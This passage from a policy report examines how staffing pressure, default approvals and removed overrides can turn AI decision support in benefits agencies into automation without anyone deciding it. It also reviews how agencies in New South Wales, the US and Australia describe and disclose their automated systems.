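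In the UK, the Article 22C safeguards would apply to the automatic award. The agency should be ready to provide them for the officers' decisions too, in case the officers' involvement turns out not to be meaningful.

### How support becomes automation

A system can change category while its code stays the same. Suppose nine officers share 180 hardship claims in a seven-hour day. Each officer has 20 claims, or 21 minutes per claim, and a file takes 15 minutes to read, so the officers can read every file and use the system's summary as a guide.

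If the agency cuts the team to six, each officer has 30 claims a day and 14 minutes per claim. A target of 30 claims a day for the original team would have the same effect. Either way, officers no longer have time to read the whole file and make a decision, so they have to rely on the summary.

Suppose the agency stops requiring an officer to approve each suspension the agent drafts, and changes the default so that drafts take effect after 24 hours unless an officer objects. A draft that no officer has read would then stop someone's rent money. The change is most tempting when officers are behind with their work, which is also when they are least able to object in time.

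Some agencies already face this pressure. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. He proposed instead that the tools "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this would be a move to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. Rojas also wanted minimal privileges for agents and continuous monitoring. He was speaking about IT and security rather than decisions on benefits, but a benefits office with the same cuts would have the same reason to drop its reviews.

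Software that the public uses can also increase the workload. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have increased submissions to government. Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely attribute the rise to AI-generated claims. That attribution is uncertain, since only some of the increases the paper charts began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Whatever the cause, a 55% rise would give the nine housing officers 31 claims each and less than 14 minutes per claim. They might then rely more on the summary, although nobody at the agency had decided that they should.

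Managers can also take away the reviewer's authority. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that assessors could override the results of Australia's aged care tool until 1 November 2025. Removing the override was enough to turn a supported decision into an automated one. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised a new form of human oversight in July 2026, after the Senate passed a bill to restore the override.

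### How agencies in New South Wales described their systems

The classification procedure depends on agencies describing their software accurately. New South Wales tested this in 2023, when its Ombudsman commissioned researchers to map automated systems across state and local government. The researchers asked about full and partial automation, with or without AI, in decisions that affect the public.

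Of 206 state departments and agencies, 77 answered, and 46 of those reported using or planning such systems. Only 35 of the 128 local councils answered. The survey found 213 systems. The Ombudsman then gave the departments another chance to respond, and the published list grew to 275, with 198 in state government and 77 in councils. The list shows where systems are used, but its total is not a reliable count because officials decided for themselves what a "system" was. Staff at the births registry, for example, disagreed about whether to report their database or the online registration service that runs on it. The housing allowance might appear as one system or four.

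Weatherall and colleagues met "significant pushback" from many officials when they described software as automated decision-making. Officials often preferred "workflow systems" or "digital systems", and some thought "automated decision-making" applied only if the software replaced the human decision-maker. The NSW Ombudsman considers it an error to assume that a system falls outside the category just because a person is involved somewhere in the process.

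The researchers could not compel officials to answer, and they accepted the officials' descriptions without independent scrutiny. They did compare the survey with websites, annual reports and procurement data. No rural council reported a system in the survey, but the public documents mentioned 150 possible systems across 67 councils, including councils of every type. Although some of these may never have gone into use, the comparison suggests that the survey missed many systems.

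Published descriptions vary greatly in how clearly they show what the software does and what is left to a person. The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) explains that, for energy rebates, a program called LARRY checks whether a customer holds a concession card, and a person then checks the name and address on the electricity bill. The public housing entry states only that the software automates the processes of the department's housing contact centre, so a tenant can't tell whether it books repairs or rejects applications.

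The agencies mostly reported that people remained involved, and nearly half of the state systems classified by technology were tools for guiding structured decisions. Weatherall and colleagues reasonably infer from this that most systems were decision support, but they did not test how much the systems influenced decisions. In a follow-up survey of 26 systems, fewer than half had legal input during design.

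### Whether duties encourage agencies to choose another label

Agencies have a reason to avoid a label that brings extra work, though the evidence from New South Wales only partly supports this explanation. The state had no specific duty to report automated systems at the time, so officials who preferred "workflow" were not avoiding one. Some told the Ombudsman informally that disclosure might attract unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using a system. Others seem to have understood the term differently.

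In the United States, federal agencies list their AI uses in a public register and must follow minimum risk practices for those they label "high-impact". Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 labelled "high-impact" and another 110 marked "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". Some of the 110 may be marked correctly, because a tool can belong to a presumed category without being a principal basis for any decision. But FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. An outside reviewer would have to examine a sample of the 110 to find out whether agencies are avoiding the label.

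The register also gives less detail about some bought software. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report uses of commercial off-the-shelf products in consolidated form, because listing every one would be impracticable. A summary tool included in an office software package could therefore be much less visible than one the agency built. Canada's register could omit some systems entirely, because the Government of Canada assembled its first version from existing documents, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions.

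An agency can also choose a reassuring description that is true but incomplete. The NDIS's *a new way of planning* says that plans under Australia's disability insurance scheme will "always be approved by real people". Guardian Australia, citing an internal briefing, reported that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Both statements could be accurate, since a person can approve every plan without being able to change any. An agency can also have an incentive to call a system automated. When the government wanted legal authority to automate, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026) used the term "automated decision making".

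Weatherall and colleagues recommend defining the scope of disclosure by what a system does and how it affects people, whatever technology it uses. They also suggest different levels of disclosure for data capture, prediction, decision support, decision-making and enforcement. The housing agency would then save less work by calling its agent decision support, because it would still have to disclose the agent. But because the agency would still choose the level, someone outside it would need the power to inspect the software and the officers' records. The researchers in New South Wales did not have that power.
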